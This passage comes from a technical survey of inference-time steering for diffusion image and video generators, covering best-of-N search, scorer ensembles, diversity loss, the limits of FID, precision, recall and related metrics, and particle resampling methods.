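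Two other searches with the same budget usually improved the score they were optimising less than best-of-N did. One tries noises close to the current best, and the other adds noise back to partly denoised images and keeps the most promising continuations. When selecting on aesthetics, they reached 6.33 and 6.31, compared with 6.38 for best-of-N. Ma and colleagues explain that both searches stay near their starting points, while best-of-N draws from anywhere in the noise space and so converges fastest on the kinds of images the scorer rates highly. Searching near the starting points should also keep more of the variation between seeds, although the DrawBench results don't measure that.

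The side effects were larger on T2I-CompBench, which checks whether an image has the right number of objects, with the right colours, shapes, materials and positions. Ma and colleagues generated two images for each of 1,800 prompts, selecting each image from 64 candidates. Selecting on aesthetics lowered the score for texture, meaning whether each object has the material given in the prompt, from 0.629 to 0.583. The score for complex prompts fell from 0.360 to 0.347, and the colour and shape scores fell slightly, but the score for spatial relations improved from 0.243 to 0.259.

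The aesthetic predictor never receives the prompt, so if looks and correct materials were unrelated among a prompt's candidates, selecting for looks would leave the average texture score unchanged. The score fell, which means that the better-looking candidates tended to have the wrong materials. ImageReward, which does receive the prompt, raised the texture score to 0.736.

### Combining several scorers

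The last row of the DrawBench table comes from an ensemble of the three scorers. Ma and colleagues rank the candidates under each scorer, average the ranks and keep the candidate with the best average. Using ranks avoids the problem of scores on different scales. The ensemble kept about half the gain in aesthetics and CLIPScore that each scorer achieved alone, and nearly three quarters of the gain in ImageReward. It also got the highest grade from Gemini.

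An ensemble can do worse than one of its members if another member is unsuited to the task. On T2I-CompBench, the same ensemble did worse than ImageReward alone in every category. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the aesthetic predictor, one of the ensemble's three members, because the task doesn't measure visual appeal.

Averaging also can't remove a preference that the scorers share. PickScore and HPSv2.1 both reward attractive faces, so a combination of the two would too. But *Follow-Your-Preference* found that an ensemble softened the scorers' conflicting preferences in brightness and colour, and gave more balanced pictures.

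Using an ensemble of scorers does not reduce the amount of drift. The ensemble still produces a single ranking of the candidates, so best-of-96 with three scorers moves as far from the base model, in KL, as best-of-96 with one. It may move towards pictures that more people like, and it may preserve more of the variety people notice if the scorers favour different compositions, but neither follows from the KL formula.

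Selection also adds to any earlier narrowing. Ma and colleagues applied their search to a version of SDXL already fine-tuned on human preferences, with 32 candidates per prompt. The search raised PickScore from 22.54 to 23.54, whereas the fine-tuning had raised it by only 0.15. In this case, p(x) in the density formula is the tuned model's distribution, so selection can't recover a composition that tuning has removed, however many candidates are drawn.

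### What the learned distribution protects

Ma and colleagues argue that their selected images "remain within the learned data distribution", because the search doesn't alter the model. They contrast this with fine-tuning on the same scorers, which can collapse a model's output to a single type of high-scoring but poor-quality image.

This claim is correct for single images. The density formula shows that selection can make an image at most N times as likely as before. If one in 10,000 base images has an artifact that the scorer rates highly, fewer than 1% of the images selected as the best of 96 candidates will have it.

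The protection is weak for common flaws. If the base model omits an object from the prompt in 5% of its images, and the scorer rates those images higher, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one of 96 candidates has the flaw. The selected image will then nearly always lack the object. It is still typical of the base model, which sometimes makes this error.

Best-of-N selection does nothing to preserve variety, since a hundred winners with the same composition can each lie well within the learned distribution. The DrawBench results can't rule out a loss of variety, because they include one image per prompt and every column of the table rates images separately. T2I-CompBench has two images per prompt, but its scores only measure whether each image is correct. Ma and colleagues did find a marked loss of variety in their ImageNet experiments.

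Variety measurements may be rare partly because they take so much computation. Ten winners of best-of-96 for one prompt require 960 images, or 28,800 calls to FLUX.1-dev. Reusing a pool of already generated and scored images takes less. Beirami and colleagues give the exact selection probabilities for a finite set of outputs, and these also work for such a pool. In a pool of 1,000, best-of-N with replacement picks the image ranked i-th from the bottom with probability (i/1000)^N − ((i − 1)/1000)^N. A researcher can use these probabilities as weights to estimate the variety for many values of N from the same pool, as long as N is much smaller than the pool. At N = 64, the top image alone gets 6.2% of the weight.

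### Video: stillness as a high score

Video adds motion as a source of variation, and some common scores are higher when there is less of it. In *Inference-Time Text-to-Video Alignment with Diffusion Latent Beam Search*, Oshima, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) generated 64 videos per prompt with a model called Latte and selected the best under each of several measures. Selecting for a consistent subject, smooth motion or attractive frames tended to give videos with little movement, because a subject that barely moves looks the same in every frame and its frames have no motion blur. Selecting for the amount of motion caused the opposite problem, with subjects that changed from frame to frame. They also found that the measure of motion tended to correlate negatively with many of the others, though they show the loss of motion only through example videos and don't give a figure for it.

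Their remedy is a weighted sum of six measures, with the weights chosen so that the sum best matches Gemini's ratings of the videos. The weights depend on the prompts, so motion counts for more when the prompt describes a stampede than when it describes a cat looking at the camera. *Video-T1* (2025) also combines several scorers, using weighted ranks, to reduce the bias of any single scorer.

Learned scorers can also miss a loss of motion. *CachedSearch* (2026) reduces the compute needed for video search by reusing intermediate computations while generating candidates. At one setting, this reduced motion by 8%, and the learned scorers failed to detect it. VideoScore, which is trained on human ratings of video, even gave higher scores to the versions with less motion. The caching caused the loss, so this isn't evidence that selection removes motion, but it does show that a search could lose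 motion without its scorer detecting it.

Oshima and colleagues compared the variety of videos produced by different search methods, measured as the average distance between videos in an embedding space. With a budget of 32, a beam search that kept several partly denoised videos at each step produced videos that scored higher and varied more than those from best-of-N. More selection steps therefore don't have to reduce variety if the search keeps several alternatives at each step.

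*LatSearch* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes the unsteered model in its comparison. It tests the text-to-video model Wan2.1-1.3B on VBench-2.0, a benchmark that scores diversity among other qualities. Best-of-4 selection with a scorer called VideoReward lowered the diversity score from 65.85 to 62.74. The benchmark's headline "creativity" score still rose, from 53.81 to 55.07, because it averages diversity with a composition score that rose by more than diversity fell.

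A three-point fall is plausible for best-of-4, which drifts by only 0.64 nats, but the evidence is limited to one model and one scorer. LatSearch itself, which scores partly denoised videos and drops the weaker ones, got 68.33 with six starting candidates, and changing its settings moved the result between about 65 and 69. The loss from best-of-4 is therefore no larger than the variation between LatSearch settings.

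## FID, recall and pairwise distance as signs of reward hacking

The VBench-2.0 diversity score is one of many automatic measures researchers use to check how steering has changed a model's output. For images, common choices are FID, precision and recall, Inception Score and the average distance between pairs of images. All of them use a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called features, or into class probabilities. They measure how far a set of images is from a reference set, how realistic the images are or how much they vary, so researchers have to infer reward hacking from these measurements.

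### FID

FID uses Inception-v3, a network that learned to classify ImageNet photographs, to get 2,048 features per image. It then reduces each set of images to two things: the mean μ of the features, and their covariance Σ, a matrix that records how much the features vary and how they vary together. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, give the formula:

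FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

The subscript r stands for the reference set, usually real photographs, and g for the generated set. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower values mean that the two sets have more similar means and covariances. With a single feature, where σ is the standard deviation, the formula becomes

FID = (μᵣ − μ_g)² + (σᵣ − σ_g)²

Suppose the reference set has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Generated images with the same mean get an FID of 0.25 if their standard deviation is either 0.5 or 1.5. Images with the same standard deviation but a mean of 0.5 also get 0.25. You therefore can't tell from a 0.25 rise in FID alone whether the images have become less varied, become more varied or shifted in mean.

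Narrowing the distribution of generated images can improve FID. Suppose the base model's images have a standard deviation of 1.5 on a single feature, and the reference images have the same mean but a standard deviation of 1. Steering that reduces the generated images' standard deviation to 1 lowers FID from 0.25 to zero, even though it removes a third of the spread.

Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, separate these cases by splitting FID into a sum of contributions from individual directions in feature space. They then check whether the two image sets differ in mean or in spread along each direction. They used this method to compare images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. More denoising steps raised the ImageReward score but made FID worse. About two thirds of the increase in FID came from one direction, which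 they matched mainly to simplicity of composition. Between 15 and 50 steps, the gap between the generated images and the photographs in this direction grew from 0.58 to 0.69 standard deviations, as the generated images moved further towards scenes with a single subject.

Most of that increase therefore came from a shift in the mean. No scorer steered the sampling, so a rise in both ImageReward and FID isn't enough to show reward hacking.

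### Precision, recall and coverage

Precision and recall measure realism and coverage separately. Both use a ball around each generated and reference image in feature space that reaches the image's k-th nearest neighbour in the same set, for a small k. Together, a set's balls mark out the region it occupies. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside the reference set's region, and recall is the share of reference images that fall inside the generated set's region.

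For example, suppose each image has one feature and k is 1. Five photographs lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so each ball extends by 1 in both directions. Three nearly identical generated images lie at 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, so their balls extend by only 0.1. All three are inside the photographs' region, so precision is 100%. Only the photograph at 2 is inside the generated region, so recall is 20%.

Adding one broken image at 10 raises recall to 60%, because its nearest neighbour is 7.9 away and its ball therefore includes the photographs at 3 and 4. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) criticises precision and recall for this sensitivity to outliers and proposes coverage as an alternative to recall. Coverage is the fraction of balls around the reference images that contain a generated image. In the example, it is 60% with or without the broken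 image.

Coverage also has a weakness, since three nearly identical images were enough to reach 60%. *Enhancing Stability in Training Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks via Selective Data Matching* (2021) cites an experiment in which coverage improved even though researchers had made the training images much less diverse.

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed*, tested six pairs of fidelity and diversity metrics on simple artificial data. In one test, the generated set lacked nine of the ten clusters in the real data. Every metric failed many of the tests. A change in recall within one experiment, with the same number of images and the same reference set, is therefore easier to interpret than the recall value itself.

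The reference sets can also differ within a single evaluation. *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* (2026) uses a standard ImageNet evaluator that calculates precision and recall from 10,000 stored real images, but FID from separate precomputed statistics.

### Inception Score

Inception Score needs no reference set. The Inception network assigns each generated image x a probability for each class y, written p(y|x). The average of these probabilities over all the images is p(y), and the score is

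IS = exp(average of KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y)))

Inception Score is high when the network assigns each image to one class with high probability and the images together cover many classes. If half the images are clearly dogs and half are clearly cats, the score is 2. If the network gives dog and cat equal probability on every image, the score is 1. But a set of one dog picture and one cat picture, each repeated 500 times, also scores 2, so Inception Score can't detect a loss of variety within a class.

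In ImageNet experiments, the labels given to the generator largely fix the mix of classes, so a rising Inception Score mostly reflects greater classifier confidence. The score can also rise well above that of real images. In tests by Yang and colleagues, 50,000 real validation photographs had an Inception Score of 232 and an FID of 1.68, while one fine-tuned generator had an Inception Score of 399 and a much worse FID of 7.71.

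### Pairwise distances and the Vendi score

LPIPS measures the distance between two images using features from several layers of a network, so it responds to texture, layout and content. Distances based on DINO or CLIP use one feature vector per image and usually equal 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two vectors. DINO learned from unlabeled images, whereas CLIP learned from images with captions, so CLIP distances depend more on things a caption would mention. Researchers measure diversity by averaging the distance over many pairs of images.

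Pairwise distance depends heavily on which pairs are averaged. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes LPIPS-A, the average over all pairs of images, from LPIPS-P, the average over pairs from the same prompt. Its test used 40 simple prompts about animals. With the same number of images per prompt, at most one pair in 40 comes from a single prompt. If steering made all the images for each prompt identical, but different prompts still gave different animals, LPIPS-P would fall to zero, while LPIPS-A would normally fall by only 2% or 3%. A large fall in LPIPS-A therefore means that images for different prompts have become more alike.

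Average pairwise distance also doesn't show how many different images there are. Suppose 50 of 100 images are copies of one picture and the other 50 are copies of an unrelated one. If identical images have a distance of 0 and unrelated ones a distance of 1, the average is about 0.5. A set of 100 different images, each at a distance of 0.5 from every other, has about the same average.

The Vendi score separates these two cases. It is a version of the effective number of kinds that works from similarities instead of categories. The calculation has three steps:

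1. Fill a square table with the similarity of every pair of images, using 1 for identical images and 0 for unrelated ones.
2. Divide every entry by the number of images and find the table's eigenvalues, which add up to 1 and play the role of the shares of different kinds.
3. Calculate the entropy of the eigenvalues and take its exponential.

Four identical images have one eigenvalue of 1 and a Vendi score of 1. Two pairs of identical images, with the pairs unrelated to each other, have two eigenvalues of 0.5 and a score of 2. Four unrelated images have four eigenvalues of 0.25 and a score of 4. If every two of the four images have a similarity of 0.5, the score is 2.9. The two sets of 100 images have scores of 2 and about 19.

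These measures use no reference set, so they are easy to apply to any prompt, but they take no account of quality.

### A score, a held-out scorer and a distance together

Results from Lee and colleagues show why variety and reward hacking need separate measurements. They optimised Stable Diffusion 1.5 for the LAION aesthetic score and used ImageReward as a held-out scorer. DRaFT and DAV fine-tune the model, while DAS steers it without changing its weights.

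| Method | Aesthetic score (optimised) | ImageReward (held out) | LPIPS-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| DAS | 7.22 | 1.07 | 0.65 |

DRaFT and DAS reached the same aesthetic score, but only DRaFT lost variety and did worse on ImageReward. DAV also lost variety, yet its ImageReward score stayed slightly above the base model's. So a fall in LPIPS doesn't imply a fall in the held-out score.

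The evidence that DRaFT reduced variety is firmer than the evidence that it reduced ImageReward. Across three runs, the standard deviation was 0.04 for LPIPS-A but 0.64 for ImageReward. Lee and colleagues took DRaFT's results from the last checkpoint before it over-optimised, so longer training would probably have made them worse. For DAS, an unchanged LPIPS-A shows that different prompts still produced different images, but it gives little evidence about the variety among images from the same prompt.

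### The ImageNet experiment

Ma and colleagues tracked several of these metrics in their ImageNet experiment and found that variety fell as the search grew. They used a deterministic sampler with SiT-XL, which generates 256 × 256 images of a requested ImageNet class. In the main runs they left out classifier-free guidance, a common setting that strengthens the influence of the prompt or class label at every denoising step.

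For each image, they drew up to 256 candidate noises and ran each one through the model with 50 calls. A classifier rated how well each result matched the requested class, and they used the noise with the highest rating to generate the final image with 250 calls. One classifier used DINO's features, and the other used CLIP to compare the image with text descriptions of the class. They generated 50,000 final images this way. At 256 candidates each, the search takes 640 million calls to the model.

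As the number of candidates grew, Inception Score and precision kept rising, but recall fell. FID suddenly began to worsen past a certain number of candidates.

Ma and colleagues explain that, because the classifiers rate each image separately, every search for a given class moves towards the kinds of images they rate highest. The selected images then fit the classifiers' biases, which can lower other measures of quality, and cluster together, which makes the set less varied. Ma and colleagues think the clustering did more to worsen FID.

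The metrics fit that diagnosis. Precision rose, so each selected image was more likely to resemble real ones, but recall fell, so the set as a whole resembled fewer of the real images. If the images had mainly become unrealistic, precision should have fallen. Precision alone can't rule out some loss of quality, though, because the feature network may miss some flaws.

The turning point in FID also fits the one-feature formula. A model without guidance produces many malformed images, which can make the generated set more scattered than the photographs. Discarding them brings the spread closer to that of the photographs and lowers FID. Once the spread falls below that level, further selection raises FID again. Narrowing therefore starts before the turning point, and recall can fall while FID is still improving.

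### Searching near a starting point

Ma and colleagues also ran the two local searches they had used on DrawBench on ImageNet. Zero-order search starts from a random noise sample, tries several neighbours at a fixed distance from it, moves to the best one and repeats. Using more than four neighbours per round seemed to make little difference.

Search over paths works on partly denoised images:

1. Denoise a few candidates to an intermediate noise level.
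2. Make several copies of each and add different fresh noise to each copy.
3. Denoise the copies by slightly more than the noise just added, then score their clean-image estimates.
4. Keep the best ones and repeat until the images are finished.

Both methods kept raising Inception Score and worsened FID less than best-of-N did. Both searches stay near each image's own random starting point, so the final set of 50,000 images keeps some of the spread of those starting points.

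As a simplified case, suppose that the noise is a single number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the score is highest at 2. Best-of-256 selects a number within 0.1 of that peak about 94% of the time. A local search that can move by at most 0.5 in total reaches the peak from only 6% of starting points. The other samples move 0.5 closer to the peak and stay about as far apart as before. The images therefore drift towards higher scores but keep most of their variety.

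If the search can move by up to 2, it reaches the peak from half of all starting points, and the results cluster again. Ma and colleagues saw this when they tried three step sizes for zero-order search. The largest gave the best Inception Score, but FID began to worsen after roughly 1,000 calls, or about 20 candidates. Local search therefore protects variety only while the total distance it covers stays small. In search over paths, longer path segments improved FID and hardly affected Inception Score.

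### The same pattern without a scorer

Precision can rise and recall can fall without reward steering. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) varied the strength of classifier-free guidance in DiT-XL/2, another ImageNet model, and compared 500 generated images from each of six classes with real ones. At a strength of 1, which means no extra guidance, precision was between 0.40 and 0.65 and average recall was 0.75. At a strength of 8, precision rose as high as 0.89 and recall fell as low as 0.025. FID was lowest at a strength of 2 and rose on either side.

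This combination appeared without a scorer, so it can't prove reward hacking. It shows only that a set of samples has become more realistic and less varied. A steering experiment therefore has to hold the guidance strength constant to separate the scorer's effect from that of guidance.

At a strength of 1, recall was high, but many of the images didn't look like real ones. A method that made images worse and more scattered could therefore seem to protect variety. Some steering methods do combine high variety with a poor FID.

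### When FID becomes the target

FID is a useful check only if nothing has optimised it. Ma and colleagues used FID as the scorer on ImageNet, starting with 1,024 randomly generated images. They repeatedly generated several candidate batches and kept the one that brought the whole set's statistics closest to ImageNet's, until they had 50,000 images. FID improved substantially at every guidance strength they tried, though they present this only as a proof of concept.

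The search could only choose among images from the base model, which limited how far it could exploit FID's weaknesses. Methods that change the pixels or the model's weights can exploit them much further. Chen started with 512 images of random noise and adjusted their pixels until their Inception features had nearly the same mean and covariance as those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 of a separate set of real photographs. Chen also proves that for any set of features that varies at all, a different distribution exists with exactly the same mean and covariance, so the FID between the two is zero.

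Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this problem "Fréchet hacking" in *AdvFD*. They added a single learned pattern to every image from an unchanged generator. The pattern was clearly visible as noise, yet it lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56. They also fine-tuned a generator to reduce the Fréchet distance in Inception features. Between 50,000 and 75,000 training steps, that distance fell by 29.4%, while the Fréchet distance in CLIP features rose by 8.5%.

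Yang and colleagues obtained an FID of 0.72 by fine-tuning directly on FID. Real validation photographs get 1.68 against the same reference, so by this measure the generated images are closer to the training photographs than other real photographs are. But in side-by-side comparisons, people preferred real photographs to images from a closely related version with an FID of 0.77. Among fine-tuned versions of a smaller model, the one with the lowest FID didn't produce the best-looking images.

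These are training and pixel-editing experiments, and they don't show that ordinary steering exploits FID. A scorer such as PickScore doesn't calculate FID, so FID can still be an independent check when PickScore guides the search. FID is no longer independent if it is used in the search or to tune the search settings.

### Photographs and base-model images as references

FID against photographs doesn't measure prior drift, because prior drift is a departure from the base model. Suppose FID is computed on a single feature, whose mean is 0 for photographs and 0.5 for the base model's images, with the same spread for both. Steering that moves the mean to 0 lowers FID against photographs from 0.25 to 0, but this drift raises FID against the base model from 0 to 0.25.

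Measuring drift therefore requires a reference set of images that the base model generated from the same prompts. Chen used such a reference for StyleGAN2-ADA, an older type of face generator with a similar trade-off. Its truncation setting pulls the random inputs towards their average, which makes the faces more typical. Each row below compares a set of images with a separate set made without truncation.

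| Truncation setting | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (none) | 5.97 | 0.817 | 0.750 |
| 0.9 | 6.97 | 0.876 | 0.698 |
| 0.7 | 22.13 | 0.931 | 0.506 |
| 0.5 | 57.89 | 0.963 | 0.221 |

Both sets in the first row come from the same generator with the same settings, yet FID isn't zero, and precision and recall are well below 1. A steering study that uses base-model images as its reference needs a row like this one, because only the change from that baseline indicates drift or collapse.

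When the reference images are photographs, FID also depends on which photographs are used. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) generated images using Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 15 to 50 denoising steps and compared them with six reference collections. As the number of steps increased, ImageReward generally rose. FID improved against two collections of faces but got worse against COCO, ImageNet and Flickr30K, which cover many subjects.

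They explain the difference with precision and recall. For CelebA-HQ, one of the face collections, precision accounted for 95% of the variation in FID and recall for almost none. For ImageNet, recall accounted for 95% and precision for 69%. These percentages are rough because each comes from a separate fit to only eight settings. But they suggest that FID against a broad collection responds strongly to lost variety, and that FID against a narrow one may not detect it.

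### Small samples and missing features

FID is biased upwards in small samples because random differences between two sets add to the distance even if both come from the same distribution. Using features from CIFAR-10, Chen got an FID of about 24 between two sets of 2,000 real images, but only 2 between sets of 25,000. Yang and colleagues note that a reliable covariance estimate for 2,048 features needs far more than 2,048 images. FID computed on one image for each of DrawBench's 200 prompts would therefore be mostly sampling error.

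Using equal numbers of images makes a comparison fairer, but FID can still favour the less diverse set. Chen simulated diversity collapse by pulling image features towards their average, and compared mild and severe cases using 200 images each. FID correctly rated the severe case as worse in only 27 of 100 comparisons, which is less often than chance. This is probably because shrinking the spread also shrinks the random error, which can give a collapsed set a lower FID than a varied one.

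FID's Inception features cause errors too. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) reviews work showing that FID can agree poorly with human judgement. For example, it underrates diffusion models that generate faces. FID also depends on how well the generated images match the mix of ImageNet classes, which is a poor basis for judging pictures of people. If a scorer gives higher scores to glossy skin or a particular kind of lighting, the resulting change in the images may barely affect their Inception features.

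### Replacements for FID

The most established alternative to FID is the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which compares how similar images are within each set and across the two sets. *Holographic generative flows with AdS/CFT* (2026) uses KID because it avoids FID's bias in small samples and doesn't assume the features follow a bell curve. But when Lee and Pak replaced FID with KID, or Inception features with features from DINOv2, a newer version of DINO, the results still depended on which collection of photographs served as the reference set.

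Several papers from 2026 propose other replacements:

- *MIND* (2026) projects the features onto many random directions. In each direction, it sorts both sets by value and averages the squared differences between matching ranks. This compares the whole shape of the distributions, so a set of images can't get a perfect result just by matching the mean and covariance.
- Yang and colleagues calculate the Fréchet distance with six different networks. They divide each result by the value for real validation photographs and average the six ratios, so real photographs score 1. SiT-XL/2 scores 8.44, although its FID of 2.12 is close to the 1.68 for photographs. They warn against treating the new measure as a replacement for human evaluation.
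- Chen proposes ZID, which combines six statistics based on how similar images are within each set. Besides an overall distance, it can indicate whether the generated images vary less or more than the reference images.

Averaging FID over several networks makes it harder to exploit. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small generator using Inception features alone, its FID improved from 3.71 to 0.76, but the six-network average worsened from 15.65 to 22.48. If only one network's features fail to capture a visible change, the distances measured with the other networks are likely to rise.

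In the one-feature example, however, the six-network average and MIND each still give the same value for a set with half the reference spread and a set with one and a half times that spread. ZID distinguishes the two. In Chen's tests on DiT-XL/2, ZID showed too much variation without guidance and too little at guidance strengths of 2, 4 and 8, for all six classes. FID was lowest, and therefore best, at a strength of 2, where the images already varied less than real ones. Chen tested guidance, truncation and the number of denoising steps, but not steering with a scorer.

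### Reading the patterns

The table below assumes that the steered and unsteered images use the same prompts, guidance strength and sample size.

| Pattern after steering | What it shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Steering score up, held-out scorers down | The gain doesn't carry over to other scorers, which is a warning sign of reward hacking. | That people would like the images less. The scorers may value competing qualities, as the aesthetic predictor and CLIPScore did on DrawBench. |
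| Steering score and held-out scorers up, variety down | The outputs have narrowed, and these scorers give no sign of lower quality. | That quality has really improved. Related scorers can share the same bias. |
| Precision up, recall down | More of the images resemble the reference set, but they cover less of it. | That the scorer's ratings are wrong, or that individual images are bad. Stronger guidance alone has the same effect. |
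| Variety intact, FID up | The images have moved away from the reference set without becoming more alike. With base-model images as the reference, this is prior drift. | That the images are worse. They may have a style the user wanted, or simpler compositions. |
| FID down | The mean and covariance of the features are closer to those of the reference set. | That the images look better or are as varied as before. If the search used FID, the fall is not independent evidence. |
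| Distance over all images unchanged | Images for different prompts are still about as different as before. | That each prompt still gives varied images. This requires distances between images for the same prompt. |

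## Particle steering and the loss of independent samples

Best-of-N finishes all its candidates before comparing them, so each candidate is an independent draw from the base model. Particle steering compares candidates while they are still noisy and replaces weak ones with copies of strong ones. This puts more of the computation into promising images, but the images from one run share part of their denoising history. In the worst case, they all descend from the same initial noise.

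### One round of sequential Monte Carlo

Most particle steering is a form of sequential Monte Carlo, a general technique for sampling from a distribution in stages. The version that Singhal and colleagues call Feynman-Kac steering is typical. It starts K particles from different random noise and then repeats four steps:

1. Propose: each particle takes some ordinary denoising steps with the base model, including fresh random noise.
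2. Score: the scorer rates each particle's clean-image estimate.
3. Weight: each particle gets a weight, called its potential, which grows exponentially with its score or with the change in its score.
4. Resample: the algorithm draws K new particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights. It may draw a particle several times or not at all.

In their main image experiments, Singhal and colleagues used four particles, λ = 10 and 100 denoising steps. They resampled every 20 steps, which saves scoring time and lets copies of the same particle diverge. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, a run took 17.4 seconds on one GPU, compared with 15.6 seconds for four independent images.

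Under the difference rule, a particle's weight at each resampling is exp(λ · change in score since the last resampling). If its successive scores are 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the changes, starting from zero, are 0.2, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.5, which add up to 0.9. The weights therefore multiply to exp(0.9λ), the factor that the reward-tilted distribution gives the finished image.

The max rule weights particles by their best score so far, and a final correction makes the product of the weights match the target. Until that correction, the rule counts the same lead again at every resampling. At λ = 10, a lead of 0.1 that lasts through four resamplings multiplies a particle's expected share relative to its rivals by e⁴, or about 55, when the target requires only e¹, or about 2.7. The correction can reduce the weight of the extra copies, but it can't bring back the particles they replaced. This is why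 the max rule tends to give less varied images than the difference rule at the same λ.

### Why unlimited particles reach the target

With infinitely many particles, the share in any given state after the first resampling is proportional to that state's share under the base model times its weight. Denoising carries these shares forward, and each later resampling multiplies in another weight. By the end, the particles follow the reward-tilted distribution, in which the share that have become image x is proportional to p(x) times the product of all the weights, or p(x) · exp(λ · r(x)).

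Particle steering works even if the intermediate scores are wrong, as long as the weights multiply to exp(λ · r(x)). If an early score is 0.3 too high, the particle gets too many copies at first, but the next change in score is 0.3 too low and removes the excess. Singhal and colleagues therefore allow any intermediate scorer.

Accurate intermediate scores do reduce the number of particles needed. Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Tree Sampling*, give the ideal score for a noisy state xₜ, which they call the soft value:

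V(xₜ) = (1/λ) · ln E[exp(λ · r(x₀)) | xₜ]

The average is over all the finished images that the base model could still produce from xₜ. If half of them would score 0 and half would score 2, the soft value is 1.43 at λ = 1 and 1.93 at λ = 10, because a larger λ gives more weight to the high-scoring images. The usual shortcut is to score the clean-image estimate, which here is a blurry average of both kinds of image.

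Jain and colleagues tested the shortcut on simple two-dimensional data, where they found the true soft value by running the base model 1,000 times from each noisy state. The shortcut had high bias and high variance, and both generally increased with noise. At the highest noise levels, the predictions of the finished data were essentially random.

Better intermediate scores can make steering much more effective. Singhal and colleagues steered a model towards requested ImageNet classes with four particles. The average probability of the requested class was 0.59 when they computed intermediate scores from the clean-image estimate, and 0.88 when they used a classifier trained on noisy images.

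### What fails with four particles

Errors in early scores cancel only if every lineage survives until later scores correct them. In a small population, an early score that is 0.3 too low can eliminate a particle, and no later score can restore it.

The usual warning sign is the effective sample size. If the weights Wᵢ add up to 1, it is

ESS = 1 / Σ Wᵢ²

Four particles with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. If one particle has all the weight, the effective sample size is 1. Suppose one particle scores 0.3 points higher than the other three, which are tied. At λ = 1, the higher-scoring particle has 31% of the weight and the effective sample size is 3.9. At λ = 10, it has 87% of the weight and the effective sample size is 1.3.

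Some samplers resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization*, do this to avoid losing particles when their weights are nearly equal. But the effective sample size depends only on the current weights. With four particles, for example, resampling often makes the weights equal again, which returns the effective sample size to 4 even if all four particles are copies of one.

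### The arithmetic of lineage loss

Resampling can eliminate lineages even when all particles have equal weight. Multinomial resampling, the most common scheme, makes K independent draws. With four particles, each draw has a 3/4 chance of missing a given particle, so the chance that all four miss it is (3/4)⁴, or about 32%. On average, 2.7 of the four particles survive.

The losses accumulate. After four rounds of resampling with equal weights, an average of only 1.6 of the four original particles have descendants, and there is a 45% chance that all the survivors come from a single original particle. This loss doesn't improve the images, because the scores played no part in which particles survived.

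Systematic resampling avoids this loss. It lays the particles end to end on a line of length K, giving each one a segment as long as its expected number of copies. It then picks a random starting point between 0 and 1 and copies the particle at that point and at each whole unit after it. A particle whose expected number of copies is 2.3 gets either two or three. Four equally weighted particles get exactly one copy each.

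The advantage depends on the weights. For a large population, the chances of losing a particle in one round are:

| Expected copies | Multinomial | Systematic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 0% |
| 1 | 37% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 90% |

Systematic resampling keeps every particle of average weight or more, but it does little to keep those with very low weights. In a single round, it can't keep more than about 1.6 times as many distinct particles as multinomial resampling.

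Systematic resampling loses most of its benefit over multinomial resampling when one weight dominates. At λ = 10, the particle with a 0.3-point lead receives an average of 3.5 of the four copies. Multinomial resampling gives it all four 57% of the time. Systematic resampling does so 48% of the time, and otherwise gives it three and keeps one other particle. The only real protection then is to make the weights less uneven, with a smaller λ or better scores.

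### Copying only the best particle

Soft value-based decoding, as Singhal and colleagues describe it, goes further by proposing k next states at each denoising step, selecting one and copying it k times for the next step. With a very large λ, this amounts to best-of-k at every step. Only one lineage survives each step, however close the scores were, so the final candidates can differ only through the noise added in the last step.

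The drift can also be much larger than for ordinary best-of-N. Choosing the best of four independent candidates once causes 0.64 nats of drift. Repeating that choice at each of 100 steps causes 64 nats along the whole denoising path, for about the same number of model calls as a single best-of-4 run. The drift in the finished image can't exceed 64 nats and is probably much smaller, because many of the choices affect noise that later steps remove. But repeated selection isn't bound by best-of-4's limit of making an image at most four times as likely as under the base model, so it can produce images that the base model would almost never generate.

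This method reduces diversity within a run as fast as possible, but separate runs start from separate noise, so someone who wants ten different images can run it ten times. The results will still be alike if the scorer keeps scoring the same composition highest, but they won't be copies of one another.

### How much variety Feynman-Kac steering loses

Copies separate somewhat because each one receives different noise after resampling. Singhal and colleagues measured the remaining diversity as the average squared distance between the CLIP vectors of the four images from one run. The table shows their results for two models steered with ImageReward under the difference rule. The GenEval score measures whether the images follow the prompt, averaged over all four particles.

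| Setting | SD 2.1 diversity | SD 2.1 GenEval | SDXL diversity | SDXL GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.295 | 0.510 | 0.286 | 0.557 |
| λ = 2 | 0.221 | 0.559 | 0.211 | 0.586 |
| λ = 10 | 0.106 | 0.578 | 0.106 | 0.603 |

For both models, λ = 2 produced more than 60% of the GenEval improvement seen at λ = 10, with about 40% of the diversity loss. Some of that loss is desirable, since images that don't match the prompt also increase the distances used to measure diversity.

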